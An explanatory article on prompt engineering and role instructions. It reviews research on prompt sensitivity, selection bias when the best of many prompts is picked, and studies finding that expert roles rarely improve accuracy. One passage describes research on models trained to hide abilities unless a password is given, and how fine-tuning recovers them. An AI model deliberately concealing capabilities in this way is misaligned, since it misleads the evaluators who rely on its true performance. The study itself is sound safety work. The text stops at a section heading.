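# Prompt engineering and role instructions: why they change what language models write, and whether they will last

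## What is prompt engineering, and what is a role instruction?

Prompt engineering is the practice of changing the wording of a language model's prompt to get better output. The prompt is the text that the model receives and then continues or answers. OpenAI's *Prompt engineering*, a guide for software developers, defines the practice as writing instructions so that a model "consistently generates content that meets your requirements". *The Prompt Report*, a survey of the research by Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues (2024), puts more emphasis on repetition, in which someone runs a prompt on a set of cases, scores the results, changes the prompt and runs it again.

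Suppose a tenant pastes a lease into a chat window and wants help with it. The tenant could write the request in at least three ways:

- Bare: "Review this lease."
- With a role instruction: "You are an experienced housing lawyer. Review this lease."
- With the audience and the standard spelled out: "Review this lease for a tenant who must sign or refuse by Friday. List every clause that could cost the tenant money beyond the rent, quote it, and mark the ones that are unusual for a one-year lease."

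A role instruction, which many papers call a persona prompt, tells the model who it is or whom to answer as. The sentence about the housing lawyer adds no facts about the lease or the tenant and doesn't specify what a good review would contain. Even so, guides to prompting have recommended sentences like it for years.

### What a model does with a prompt

A language model assigns probabilities to text. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for any run of tokens it computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. To produce an answer, the software picks a token using those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the computation on the longer text. Schulhoff and colleagues give the usual formula:

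$$p(A \mid T, Q) = \prod_{i=1}^{|A|} p_{\text{LM}}(a_i \mid T, Q, a_{1:i-1})$$

$Q$ is the question, $T$ is the rest of the prompt (instructions, examples, perhaps a role), and $A$ is the answer, made up of the tokens $a_1, a_2$ and so on. The right-hand side multiplies together the probabilities of the answer tokens, each given everything before it. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the whole answer has a probability of 0.36.

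$T$ appears in every factor of that product, so a single sentence at the top of a prompt can change every word of the answer. Changing $T$ does not change the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. Prompt engineering is a search for the $T$ that gets the best average score on some set of cases, and which $T$ is best depends heavily on the score chosen. A prompt that gets the best ratings for style from readers may not increase the number of correct exam answers.

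The formula applies to any text, not just questions and answers. Microsoft's prompting guide illustrates this with the Gettysburg Address: a model given the first few words continues the speech. A model likewise answers a question because an answer is the most likely text to follow it. Which text is most likely depends on the model's training.

### How training changes the likely answer

A base model has learned only to predict text, much of it from the web. Given "Review this lease.", it might continue with a second request or the next line of an imaginary email. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting the next token on a webpage is a different objective from following a user's instructions. Post-training is everything developers do to a model after it has learned to predict text.

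Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI built InstructGPT from GPT-3, the company's 2020 base model. They hired 40 contractors to write examples of good responses and fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with such examples, a step called instruction tuning. The contractors then ranked competing outputs for about 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a second model, the reward model, to predict the rankings. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to produce high-scoring outputs more often, with scores from the reward model.

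The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to a GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time. When the team gave GPT-3 a prompt with examples to make it better at following instructions, the contractors still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time. So a careful prompt closed part of the gap, but training improved the responses more, even without such a prompt. Chat models trained this way also write in the voice of a helpful assistant by default. A role instruction replaces or modifies this default persona.

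A later addition is reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check, such as a number in a maths problem or code that must pass tests. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) favours this method where it applies because a reward model's errors could swamp the training signal. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes training on roughly 100,000 prompts from mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat, with some answers scored by a program and others by another language model. This sort of training produces reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

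According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of post-training, reinforcement learning reshapes the attempts a model already makes and "cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes". If that is right, reinforcement learning and a good prompt both make a model produce more often a behaviour it was already capable of, but the prompt has to be supplied again in every conversation.

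### From worked examples to "act as"

People were prompting language models before GPT-3, but GPT-3 turned prompting into a method. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) kept the model's weights fixed and varied only the text before the question. In zero-shot prompting, the model gets an instruction but no worked examples. In few-shot prompting, it also gets some examples, typically between 10 and 100 in their tests. On the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several, which matched or beat models fine-tuned for the task under the same closed-book conditions. Schulhoff and colleagues trace the name "prompt engineering" to two 2021 papers, one by Radford and colleagues and one by Reynolds and McDonell.

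Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, changed what the examples contained. Each one now showed the intermediate steps along with the answer, and the model imitated the steps. Asking a model to write out its steps before the answer is chain-of-thought prompting. A few months later Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, dropped the examples and put one sentence before the answer: "Let's think step by step." They used text-davinci-002, an InstructGPT model, and these are its scores on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems that take several steps:

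| | Answer only | Steps, then answer |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 17.7% | 78.7% |
| Eight examples | 33.8% | 93.0% |

The five-word sentence raised accuracy far more than eight ordinary examples did. On GSM8K, a harder set of word problems, it raised accuracy from 10.4% to 40.7%. But on a test of common-sense questions, accuracy fell from 68.8% to 64.6%, and small models gained little. These results are from 2022, and such phrases have helped later models less.

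Kojima and colleagues tried 16 prompt wordings on MultiArith, one of which comes close to a role. "Let's think like a detective step by step" scored 70.3%, lower than the same sentence without "like a detective". "Let's think" scored 57.5%, and "Abrakadabra!" scored 15.5%, slightly worse than adding nothing. The improvement seems to have come from "step by step", while "like a detective" didn't seem to help and may have hurt. However, results from one model on one dataset are thin evidence about roles in general.

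Roles became popular with ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Within weeks, the developer Fatih Kadir Akın started *Awesome ChatGPT Prompts*, a public collection in which nearly every entry begins "I want you to act as", followed by a role such as travel guide, stand-up comedian or Linux terminal. *The History of Awesome ChatGPT Prompts*, from prompts.chat, reports that the project has more than 142,000 stars (user bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub and credits the "act as" pattern with dramatic improvements in quality. Companies began hiring prompt engineers in 2023, and in January 2024 the news outlet The Markup described assigning a role as a common suggestion in the "mountains of guides" online.

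The model developers gave the same advice. Google Cloud lists "Assign a role" among its best practices. *Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) cites OpenAI's suggestion of a "world-class Python developer" and a template from Claude's developer, Anthropic, that opens "You are an expert AI tax analyst". An earlier Anthropic guide called roles the most powerful use of the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before a conversation. It said roles would improve accuracy in complex work such as legal analysis and make the tone more suitable.

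Role instructions are only a small part of the practice. Schulhoff and colleagues sorted 58 text-based techniques into six families:

- Zero-shot techniques change the instruction alone; role instructions belong here, and so do requests for a style.
- Few-shot techniques concern which worked examples to include, and in what order and format.
- Thought generation, the family of chain-of-thought prompting, gets the model to write out its reasoning.
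- Decomposition breaks a problem into smaller questions and has the model answer those.
- Ensembling collects several answers to one problem and often takes the most common.
- Self-criticism returns an answer to the model with a request to check or improve it.

### Three jobs a prompt can do

These families group prompts by form, but a prompt's function is more useful for judging whether a technique should work and whether it will keep working. A prompt can give the model information, specify the task, or elicit an ability.

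Prompts clearly need to supply information the model lacks. A model cannot review a lease it has not received, and better training will not change that. OpenAI's guide tells developers to include private data that was not part of the model's training.

Specification means telling the model the intended audience, format, purpose and standard. People leave much of this out. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) tested 60 plausible requirements across three tasks, leaving some out of each prompt and checking automatically whether the output met them anyway. It often did, but inconsistently, and performance on the unstated requirements was more likely to drop when the model changed. Putting every requirement into one prompt didn't solve the problem, because performance fell as the instructions became long and complex. Anthropic's current guide, *Prompting best practices*, compares the model to a brilliant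 new employee who lacks context. The comparison fits specification well because more talent would not supply the missing instructions.

Elicitation means getting a model to use an ability it already has but does not show by default. The standard example is adding "Let's think step by step" to an arithmetic problem. The phrase contains nothing about the problem itself, so the model must already have been able to solve it. The phrase also involves a little specification, because it asks for a different kind of output. Safety researchers care about elicitation because they need to know what a model can do at its best. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, warn that simple prompting often fails to bring out a model's full abilities. They trained models to hide certain abilities unless the prompt contained a password, then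 tried to recover those abilities without it. Fine-tuning usually worked if they had high-quality demonstrations to train on. A poor answer to one prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability.

Even a simple worked example can be hard to sort into one of these jobs. Suppose a prompt shows film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative". A model may learn the labelling rule from the examples, in which case they supplied information. Or it may recognise a task it met many times in training, so that the examples only pointed to an existing ability. Brown and colleagues deliberately left this question open for GPT-3. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023) treats task learning and task recognition as separate mechanisms that occur under different conditions.

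### Where a role instruction fits

"You are an experienced housing lawyer" specifies how the model should do the task. A lawyer who reviews a lease for a client takes the client's side, goes through the clauses and lists the risks, so the word "lawyer" replaces a paragraph of instructions. The same sentence might also elicit approaches that are more likely to reach a correct answer. Basil and colleagues describe this reasoning behind expert roles as statistical, because it relies on the persona being associated with such approaches. If the lease review improves, either effect could be responsible. Telling them apart would take at least one more prompt, which spells out the lawyer's instructions without mentioning a lawyer.

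*Is Role Prompting Effective?* (Schulhoff, 2024) similarly treats accuracy and control over style as separate questions. Asking a model to write about sailing "like a pirate" clearly changes the style, but that doesn't show whether "You are a math professor" helps with algebra.

The published examples tend to blur this distinction. Many of the "act as" prompts combine a role, a task and format rules. The Linux terminal prompt, for example, includes rules to reply in a single code block and omit explanations. Anthropic's earlier guide has a more instructive pair of prompts about a software contract. One is a plain request for an analysis of the risks, and its sample answer describes the agreement as "standard". The other begins "You are the General Counsel of a Fortune 500 tech company", and its sample answer includes advice not to sign. But the second prompt also contains information (the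 software is for the company's core data infrastructure) and a specification (a request for a professional opinion). The sample answers contradict each other about the contract's terms, since the customer keeps ownership of its modifications in one and the vendor gains joint ownership in the other. Anthropic does not print the contract, so readers cannot check which answer is right, and the pair is not evidence that the role improved accuracy.

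Anthropic's current guide, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, still recommends giving the model a role and adds that even a single sentence makes a difference. It says a role "focuses Claude's behavior and tone", but its advice on roles no longer mentions accuracy.

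## Why do many researchers distrust prompt engineering?

Researchers who distrust prompt engineering mostly doubt the evidence for the claim, common in prompting guides, that better wording brings better answers. Changing a colon or a space in a prompt can make scores jump, nonsensical prompts sometimes work as well as sensible ones, and many popular tips stop working when tested on enough questions. Researchers sympathetic to the practice share some of this unease. Schulhoff and colleagues wrote that language models "are being cajoled, not programmed" and can react strongly to details that have no obvious reason to matter.

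### Trivial changes can move scores

A prompt with worked examples needs a layout. One person might put "Passage:" and "Answer:" on one line, separated by two vertical bars, and another might use capitals and a line break. A human reader would treat both layouts the same way. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, tested whether language models do too.

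They took 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks and drew ten equivalent layouts at random for each. The instruction, the worked examples and the order of the examples stayed the same. For each task they computed the spread, which is the accuracy with the best layout minus the accuracy with the worst:

$$\text{spread} = \max_i m(p_i, D) - \min_i m(p_i, D)$$

Here $m(p_i, D)$ is the model's accuracy on the dataset $D$ with layout $p_i$. The median spread was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest was 76 points, on LLaMA-2-13B, an open model that Meta released in 2023. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. Larger models, more worked examples and instruction tuning did not eliminate the spread.

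This makes models hard to compare. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points with one layout, there was a 14% chance that the other model would lead by at least 2 points with another layout. In 76% of those reversals, both results were statistically significant. Researchers couldn't fix the problem by agreeing on the best layout, because a layout that suited one model often didn't suit another.

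Some of this variation may have come from the scoring rather than the models. Sclar and colleagues mostly scored by ranking, where a program checked which of the permitted answers had the highest probability. A layout can disturb that ranking even if the model would give the right answer when writing freely. But the spreads were even larger when they instead required the output to begin with the exact expected answer.

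Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argued that scoring of this kind had produced much of the reported sensitivity. They tested 12 paraphrased templates on seven models and six benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). They scored the responses both by such fixed rules and with a second language model as a judge, which was given the correct answer and checked whether the response meant the same thing. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the rules gave Google's Gemma-2 scores from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. The ranking of four open models also became much more consistent across templates, with the average correlation rising from 0.30 to 0.92. On a mathematics benchmark whose rules could recognise equivalent expressions, rule-based scoring was about as stable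 as the judge.

That is a strong reply to the most dramatic numbers. In Hua and colleagues' own test, a range of 65 points nearly vanished. They didn't rescore the 2023 experiments, though, so it is unclear how much of the 76 points would remain. The reply also has a practical limit, because software that reads a model's output by fixed rules will fail in the same way as a crude scorer, even when the model's answer is correct.

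In Hua and colleagues' study, human annotators also checked the answers to 50 questions from each of six benchmarks under all 12 templates. The 12 answers were all right or all wrong for 88% of the questions on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, but for only 52% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 PhD-level science questions with four options each. Across all six benchmarks the figure was 73%, which the researchers took as a sign of robustness. But it also means that for about one question in four, the template determined whether the model got it right, and the averages were stable because the gains and losses cancelled out.

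In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) tested four models and also found that a single template was rarely the best or worst for every example. On average, 54% of the variability for individual examples came from the interaction between the phrasing and the example. Wording can therefore greatly affect the answer to a single question even if it barely changes a benchmark score.

A user may not notice that a prompt's wording has affected the result. *When Stability Fails* (2026) reports an experiment in which models received the same gene-expression data and had to rank the 20 most relevant genes. Given two similar wordings of the request, some models chose nearly the same genes both times, but others chose lists with very little overlap, even where each wording gave highly stable results over repeated runs. A biologist who reran one prompt five times would see five similar lists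 and have no hint that a slightly different request would have produced a different one.

Safety tests also have this problem. *AfriSyCo* (2026) measured how assertive framing affects sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with what it is told. The effect was 42.5, 28.5 or 20.1 points, depending on which of three families of wording the test used. The direction was the same each time, but a researcher who tried only one family could have reported an effect about twice as large as a researcher who tried only another.

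On some tests, the newest models are clearly less sensitive to how they are prompted. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave eight reasoning models 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test under three prompts: the bare question, the question with an expert instructor role and a prescribed method, and the question with an instruction to reply with a single letter and nothing else. GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, Ku showed statistically that the prompts were equivalent to within 2 points. But a model that gets 98% of the questions right has almost no room to improve, so these results are weak evidence about harder work. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review, argues that later models depend less on carefully made examples but can still react to the requested output format, the structure of the conversation or the available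 tools.

### Prompts may work for reasons unrelated to their meaning

Suppose a prompt does raise a score. It is natural to assume that the model did better because of what the prompt said. Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, put that assumption to the test with a task in which the model reads one sentence and decides whether a second follows from it. They wrote more than 30 templates to hold the two sentences, before running any of the tests:

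- Instructive templates asked the right question, such as "Can we infer that" followed by the second sentence.
- Misleading templates asked a different question, such as whether the text was sports news.
- Irrelevant templates inserted an unrelated remark, for instance that stock becomes too strong if bonito flakes boil for more than a few seconds.
- Null templates contained the two sentences and nothing else.

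They fine-tuned several models on up to 256 labelled examples written in each template, and gave GPT-3 its examples in the prompt instead. The models learned just as fast with irrelevant templates, such as a remark about fish stock, as with instructive ones. This held for every model and any number of examples. Null templates did far worse. Results for misleading templates were mixed, but the wording had some influence, since each model did significantly better with proper instructions than with at least one kind of misleading template.

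The labelled examples explain much of this, because a model that has seen enough of them can work out the task whatever the sentence in the middle says. Without examples, most of the models barely beat guessing. An exception was T0++, which had received the most instruction tuning of the models tested and was the only one whose accuracy differed significantly across all the kinds of template. Developers now use instruction tuning routinely, so the 2021 result is weak evidence about a current chat model that gets an instruction and no examples.

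Webson and Pavlick's comparison with people also calls for caution. *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (2023), which reuses their set-up, points out that they assumed people would do much better with good instructions than with misleading or irrelevant ones. If people also do well with irrelevant instructions, the models' success with them is less surprising.

With any model, though, adding a sentence to a prompt may raise accuracy for reasons unrelated to the sentence's meaning. A fair test therefore needs an irrelevant control sentence, like the "Abrakadabra!" that Kojima and colleagues tried alongside "Let's think step by step".

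The best-known example of a prompt that works for no apparent reason comes from Battle and Gollapudi's *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Eccentric Automatic Prompts* (2024). They built 60 system prompts from short phrases such as "You are an expert mathematician" and "This will be fun!", and tested them with three open models on math word problems from GSM8K. Nearly every pattern they noticed had an exception, and they concluded that "the only real trend may be no trend". They then used a program to search for better prompts, with each model generating its own prompts. The best prompt for Llama2-70B on one set of 50 questions asked the model to "plot a course through this turbulence" and supplied the start of its answer, written as a captain's log from *Star Trek*.

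Battle and Gollapudi concluded that the automatic prompts performed better and generalised better than the hand-written ones. Their own numbers support much less than that. They used two sets of questions, one for the automatic search and one for evaluating the prompts. These are the scores for Llama2-70B with the larger sets:

| Questions per set | Prompt | On the search questions | On the evaluation questions |
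|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Best hand-written | 44% | 68% |
| 50 | Automatic (*Star Trek*) | 66% | 52% |
| 100 | Best hand-written | 39% | 70% |
| 100 | Automatic | 61% | 60% |

The program chose its prompts for their scores on the search questions, while the "best" hand-written prompts were those that scored highest on the evaluation questions. Each prompt outscored its counterpart on the questions used to select it. Battle and Gollapudi averaged the two scores, which put the automatic prompts slightly ahead, but an average of two biased scores doesn't settle which prompt is better.

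On the 50 evaluation questions, the *Star Trek* prompt did worse than all 60 hand-written combinations, including the one with no system prompt, which scored 60%. That is a difference of only four questions, so it doesn't show that *Star Trek* harms arithmetic either. The drops of 24 or 31 points for the hand-written prompts need further explanation, because their scores on the evaluation questions were too close together for lucky selection to produce drops that large. Perhaps the search questions were harder for them. A third set of questions, not used to choose either prompt, would have been a fairer test.

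### Picking the best of many prompts rewards luck

Selection can manufacture an improvement even when every prompt is equally good. Suppose a team tries 20 prompts on 200 questions, and the model's true accuracy is 60% with each of them. The measured scores will still differ by luck. The standard error, which is the typical distance between a measured score and the true one, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{200}} \approx 0.035,$$

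or about 3.5 points. The team picks the prompt with the highest score. Among 20 independent scores that follow a normal distribution, the highest lies on average 1.87 standard errors above the true value, and $1.87 \times 3.5 \approx 6.5$. So the team can expect to announce a prompt that scores 66.5%, although it is no better than the other 19.

The 6.5 points assume that the errors are independent, as if each prompt had faced its own random set of 200 questions. In practice all 20 prompts face the same set. If the questions happen to be easy, all the scores rise together, and that doesn't help any prompt beat its rivals. If the errors of any two prompts have a correlation of $\rho$, the expected advantage of the winner shrinks to

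$$6.5 \times \sqrt{1-\rho} \text{ points}.$$

The correlation arises because the model gets some questions right or wrong whatever the prompt. Suppose it always gets 100 of the 200 questions right and 60 wrong, and has an even chance on each of the remaining 40. Its accuracy is still 60%, but only those 40 questions can separate the prompts. The number it gets right among them has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{40 \times 0.5 \times 0.5} \approx 3.2$ questions, or 1.6 points. The best of 20 prompts will then look about 3 points better than it is. That is less than half of 6.5, but the gains claimed for many published tips are about that size.

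The team can reduce this kind of luck by running every prompt ten times and averaging the scores, which cuts the winner's expected advantage from 3 points to about 1. But prompts that are equally good overall can still suit different questions, as Sadrieh's results show. A prompt that wins because it happens to suit these 200 questions will win again every time the team reruns them. So the team should also compare the winner with the plain prompt on a second set of questions that had no role in the choice.

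Ku's law school test includes an example of small-sample error. On the most recent official exam, which has 77 questions, the small reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B scored 53.2% with the bare question and 70.1% when the prompt demanded only a letter. The differences among the three prompts were statistically significant ($p = 0.01$). On the 1,037 questions, the model scored 63.2% and 62.7% with the same two prompts. Ku tested eight models, and the chance that at least one would show a result this extreme by luck is about 8%, so the result isn't very surprising.

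Selection can also happen when researchers write up their results. In 2023, Li and colleagues introduced EmotionPrompt, which adds lines such as "This is very important to my career" to a task, and reported a relative improvement of 115%. In *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (2024), Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff rechecked the published numbers and found that the claim rested on the best-performing of 11 emotional lines. Averaged over all 11, the relative improvement across the benchmarks was 2.58%. When they tested the technique on six models with 750 hand-checked questions, the gain was 1%, which was not significant. Of the other techniques they tested, only repeating the question produced a significant gain, and only on the two Llama 3 models.

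The same arithmetic applies to the 2023 layout results. If ten equally good layouts with 60% accuracy were each tested on their own 1,000 questions, their scores would show a spread of nearly 5 points by luck. Sclar and colleagues used the same questions for every layout, which reduces the effect of luck. Some of their median spread of 7.5 points is probably still noise, but the 76-point spread is not.

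### Popular tips do badly in controlled tests

In 2025 a group at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania began testing popular prompting advice with many more runs than most people use. *Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) started with politeness. The researchers asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond 100 times per prompt, using one prompt that began "Please answer the following question" and another that began "I order you to answer the following question".

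They then counted how many questions each model got right in all 100 runs, in at least 90, or in at least 51. Five of the six comparisons between "Please" and "I order" showed no significant difference. In the sixth, the share of questions that GPT-4o-mini got right in at least 51 runs was about 7 percentage points higher with "Please".

But on one individual question, GPT-4o's accuracy differed by 61 percentage points between the two prompts, and on another by 63 points in the opposite direction. With 100 runs per prompt, the standard error of such a difference is at most about 7 points, so these swings weren't due to chance. They cancelled out across the benchmark, and Meincke and colleagues found no way to predict which wording would help on which question.

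An instruction about formatting had a clearer effect. Without a sentence telling the model how to format its answer, the share of questions that GPT-4o got right in all 100 runs fell by 8.6 percentage points, and GPT-4o-mini's share fell by 12.1. The difference wasn't significant when a question needed only 51 correct runs to count. The format sentence seems to have made the answers more consistent, though it may also have made them easier to score, as Hua and colleagues would suspect.

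Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) then tested threats and rewards in *I'll pay you or I'll kill you*. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin had remarked that models tend to do better if someone threatens them. The team tried eight additions to a plain prompt, including tips of $1,000 and a trillion dollars, threats to punch the model and to kick a puppy, and an email warning that the model would be shut down if it failed. They tested five models on GPQA Diamond and 100 engineering questions from another benchmark, running every question 25 times in each condition.

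None of the additions reliably helped. Of the 80 comparisons with the plain prompt, 15 were statistically significant, compared with about four expected by chance. But 14 of the 15 came from two Gemini models, and some of them were worse results. The email made results worse because the models responded to it instead of answering the question. The one notable gain was about 10 points on the engineering questions, for Gemini 2.0 Flash alone, from a long story about a mother who needs cancer treatment. That story also tells the model that it is an expert and will receive a billion dollars, so it is unclear whether emotion, role or money caused even this gain.

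Chance may explain why so many people believe in these tips. Meincke told Knowledge at Wharton, the school's online magazine, that a model may answer the same hard question correctly only a few times in 25 or 30 attempts. Someone who gets a wrong answer, adds a threat and tries again will sometimes get the right answer. The threat looks effective, but asking again without it might have worked just as well.

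In *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Dobariya (2026) later tested a wider range of tones on four models, some of them newer. They put seven openings, from flattery to a threat of permanent termination, before 570 multiple-choice questions and ran each condition ten times. The gap in accuracy between the best and worst tone was 0.8 points for GPT-5-nano, 1.2 for GPT-4o, 2.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Answer length varied far more, by up to 44%, which matters to anyone who pays for output by the token.

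The difference in answer length looks more like an effect of the instructions in the openings than of their tone. The rude opening included an instruction not to "give any extra text", and the neutral one asked for a single letter. For each of the four models, one of these two openings produced the shortest answers. The polite openings didn't ask for brevity. Kumar and Dobariya kept the openings about equally long, but they didn't keep the instructions equivalent.

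### Is prompting a way to do science?

Some critics think prompt engineering shouldn't be called "engineering". *Context Engineering* (2026), a paper on AI systems for companies, accepts that good prompts improve results but classifies prompting as a craft. It describes "the art of prompting" as a euphemism for not yet understanding what one is doing.

Holtzman and Tan (2025), in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, reply that this criticism confuses two activities. They define prompt engineering as the search for the best prompt for one model, task and dataset, usually without trying to explain why it works. In prompt science, researchers vary prompts systematically to discover regularities in how models behave. They must make claims that an experiment could refute, for example that adding "Let's think step by step" improves accuracy on mathematics benchmarks.

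One of their examples concerns shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. Researchers found that an early version of GPT-4 could decode such a cipher but had trouble encoding the same one. Models also did much better with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, which are common on the web, than with other shifts. This suggests that the ability depends on how often a pattern appears in the training data. The researchers found this by changing one thing in the prompt and observing the output, without examining the model's internals. Psychologists study people in much the same way, but a person remembers earlier trials, while a model can start each trial with no memory of the last.

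Lucky selection and unexplained tricks are reasons to distrust the hunt for winning prompts, but not controlled comparisons of two prompts, like those the Wharton group used to show that threats don't help. The distinction isn't perfectly clean, since the same experiment can serve both purposes.

Holtzman and Tan argue that prompts are brittle because a model with little context has to infer a lot from small cues, including who wrote the text and what they want. Sensitivity to those cues makes prompts harder to engineer but gives experimenters more to study. Their explanation is plausible for changes in tone or vocabulary, but it is harder to see what a model could usefully infer from an extra space. Part of the measured sensitivity also came from the scoring.

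Their answer to "prompt hacking", the complaint that people can keep changing a prompt until the score looks good, is weaker. They say that a model can't be evaluated without a prompt, so if a better prompt gives better results, the model and prompt together really have that ability, and the actual problem is too little optimisation. They are right that evaluation requires a prompt, and this matters for elicitation. But their argument only works if the improvement is real. Trying more prompts makes it more likely that one will score well by luck, so the best one still has to be tested on new questions.

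Critics have a stronger case when they object that findings about prompts won't carry over from one model to another. Few-shot and chain-of-thought prompting did work across many families of models once the models were large enough, but the story about the mother with cancer helped one model on one set of questions.

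## Do role instructions make answers more accurate?

Role instructions usually don't make answers much more accurate, and any gains are unreliable. Researchers have tested them on tens of thousands of questions with checkable answers. Most of the large gains they reported came from prompts that changed something else along with the role, or from picking the best of many roles after seeing the scores. A fair test needs a control prompt without the role, and the studies used different control prompts.

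### The early gains came from more than a role

*Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting* (Kong, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) reported the main early positive result. It tested a 2023 version of GPT-3.5 on 12 datasets, with about 9,700 questions in total, covering arithmetic, common sense and small puzzles such as joining the last letters of several names. The control prompt contained only the question.

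They built their prompt in two stages. First they wrote a role to suit the task, which for arithmetic was an excellent math teacher who always teaches problems correctly, with the user as a student. They sent this to the model, collected several replies and picked the one that seemed to play the role most fully. In the second stage they put the role and the chosen reply before every question, so the conversation already contained a reply written in the role.

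This prompt beat the bare question on 10 of the 12 datasets and roughly tied on the other two, where the model already scored above 97%. These are the results on five of them:

| Dataset | Questions | Bare question | "Let's think step by step" | Role-play prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra, five options) | 254 | 53.5% | 53.9% | 63.8% |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 1,319 | 76.0% | 79.6% | 78.2% |
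| Last Letter | 500 | 23.8% | 53.2% | 84.2% |
| Coin Flip | 500 | 55.2% | 98.8% | 89.4% |
| Shuffled Objects | 750 | 38.7% | 73.5% | 67.7% |

The last three rows show the study's largest gains, from 29 to 60 points. They are also the three datasets where GPT-3.5 did not write out its steps when given only the question. Kong and colleagues concluded that a role leads the model to reason step by step without being told to. The results fit that claim, and on two of the three datasets a plain request for steps worked better than the role. On the nine datasets where the model already wrote out its steps, the role-play prompt's median gain was about 2 points.

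The team also tested parts of the prompt. On AQuA, a single sentence telling the model it was a math teacher scored 57.1%. A fuller description of the teacher raised that to 60.2%, and adding the model's chosen reply brought it to 63.8%. The short sentence that prompting guides recommend accounted for 3.6 points of the 10.3-point gain, or nine questions out of 254, which could easily be luck. On Last Letter, a teacher role that also described the task scored 60.8%, and the chosen reply added another 23 points. Bland replies that offered help without mentioning the role added 9 to 15 points, so some of the gain came from having any friendly exchange before the question.

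The kind of expert named in the role mattered little. On AQuA, the model scored 60.2% when told it was a mathematician and 59.8% when told it was a police officer, a difference of one question. On SVAMP, a set of 1,000 simpler arithmetic problems, it scored 82.3% in both roles, against 75.3% for the bare question. If the role worked by calling up mathematical expertise, the mathematician role should have produced better scores than the police officer role. Roles that implied incompetence did lower accuracy, as expected. When told it was a "math rookie", the model scored 45.3% on AQuA, 8 points below the bare question.

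*Persona is a Double-edged Sword* (Kim, Yang and Jung, 2024) tested GPT-4, a later version of GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, on the same 12 datasets. A model picked a one-sentence role to suit each question, and results were averaged over three runs. Across the six arithmetic datasets, the role raised average accuracy by 1 to 2 points. Llama 3 did worse with the role on 7 of the 12 datasets.

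With a role, GPT-4's accuracy on Last Letter rose from 19.8% to 92.8%, while Llama 3 scored about 86% with or without one. This again suggests that a role helps a lot only when a model performs far below its ability without one. The averages also hid many changes in both directions. In one comparison on AQuA, the role corrected wrong answers on 15.8% of the questions and turned correct answers wrong on another 13.8%.

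### None of 162 roles beat having no role

In *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2024) looked for a role that would help in general. They used 2,410 multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, covering 26 subjects from international law to college physics. They tested 112 occupations and 50 other roles, mostly relationships such as mother or friend, on nine open models from four families (Flan-T5, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5). Some prompts told the model who it was ("You are a lawyer") and others told it who it was talking to ("You are talking to a lawyer"). The control prompt contained only the question.

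None of the 162 roles made answers significantly more accurate than using no role. Most made no significant difference, and some made answers less accurate. Two of the Qwen2.5 models showed no significant change with any of the roles.

Prompting guides recommend roles that match the subject, such as a lawyer for legal questions. Zheng and colleagues tested this too, and matching roles did better than mismatched ones by 0.4 percentage points. The difference was statistically significant, but it amounts to one more correct answer in 250. Kim and colleagues had cited a 2023 draft of this study as evidence that matching roles improve performance, but in the published results, matching roles were not significantly better than no role at all.

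The study found one large gain in accuracy, but it would require choosing the best of the 162 roles separately for each question. With 162 attempts at a four-option question, some will land on the right option by luck whenever the wording shifts the answer at all. The gain is therefore weaker evidence than Zheng and colleagues thought for their view that the right role exists for each question but is hard to find. The researchers also trained classifiers to predict the best role in advance, but these did barely better than picking a role at random, and on Qwen2.5-72B the selection methods did worse than random.

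### Irrelevant details can do more harm than expertise does good

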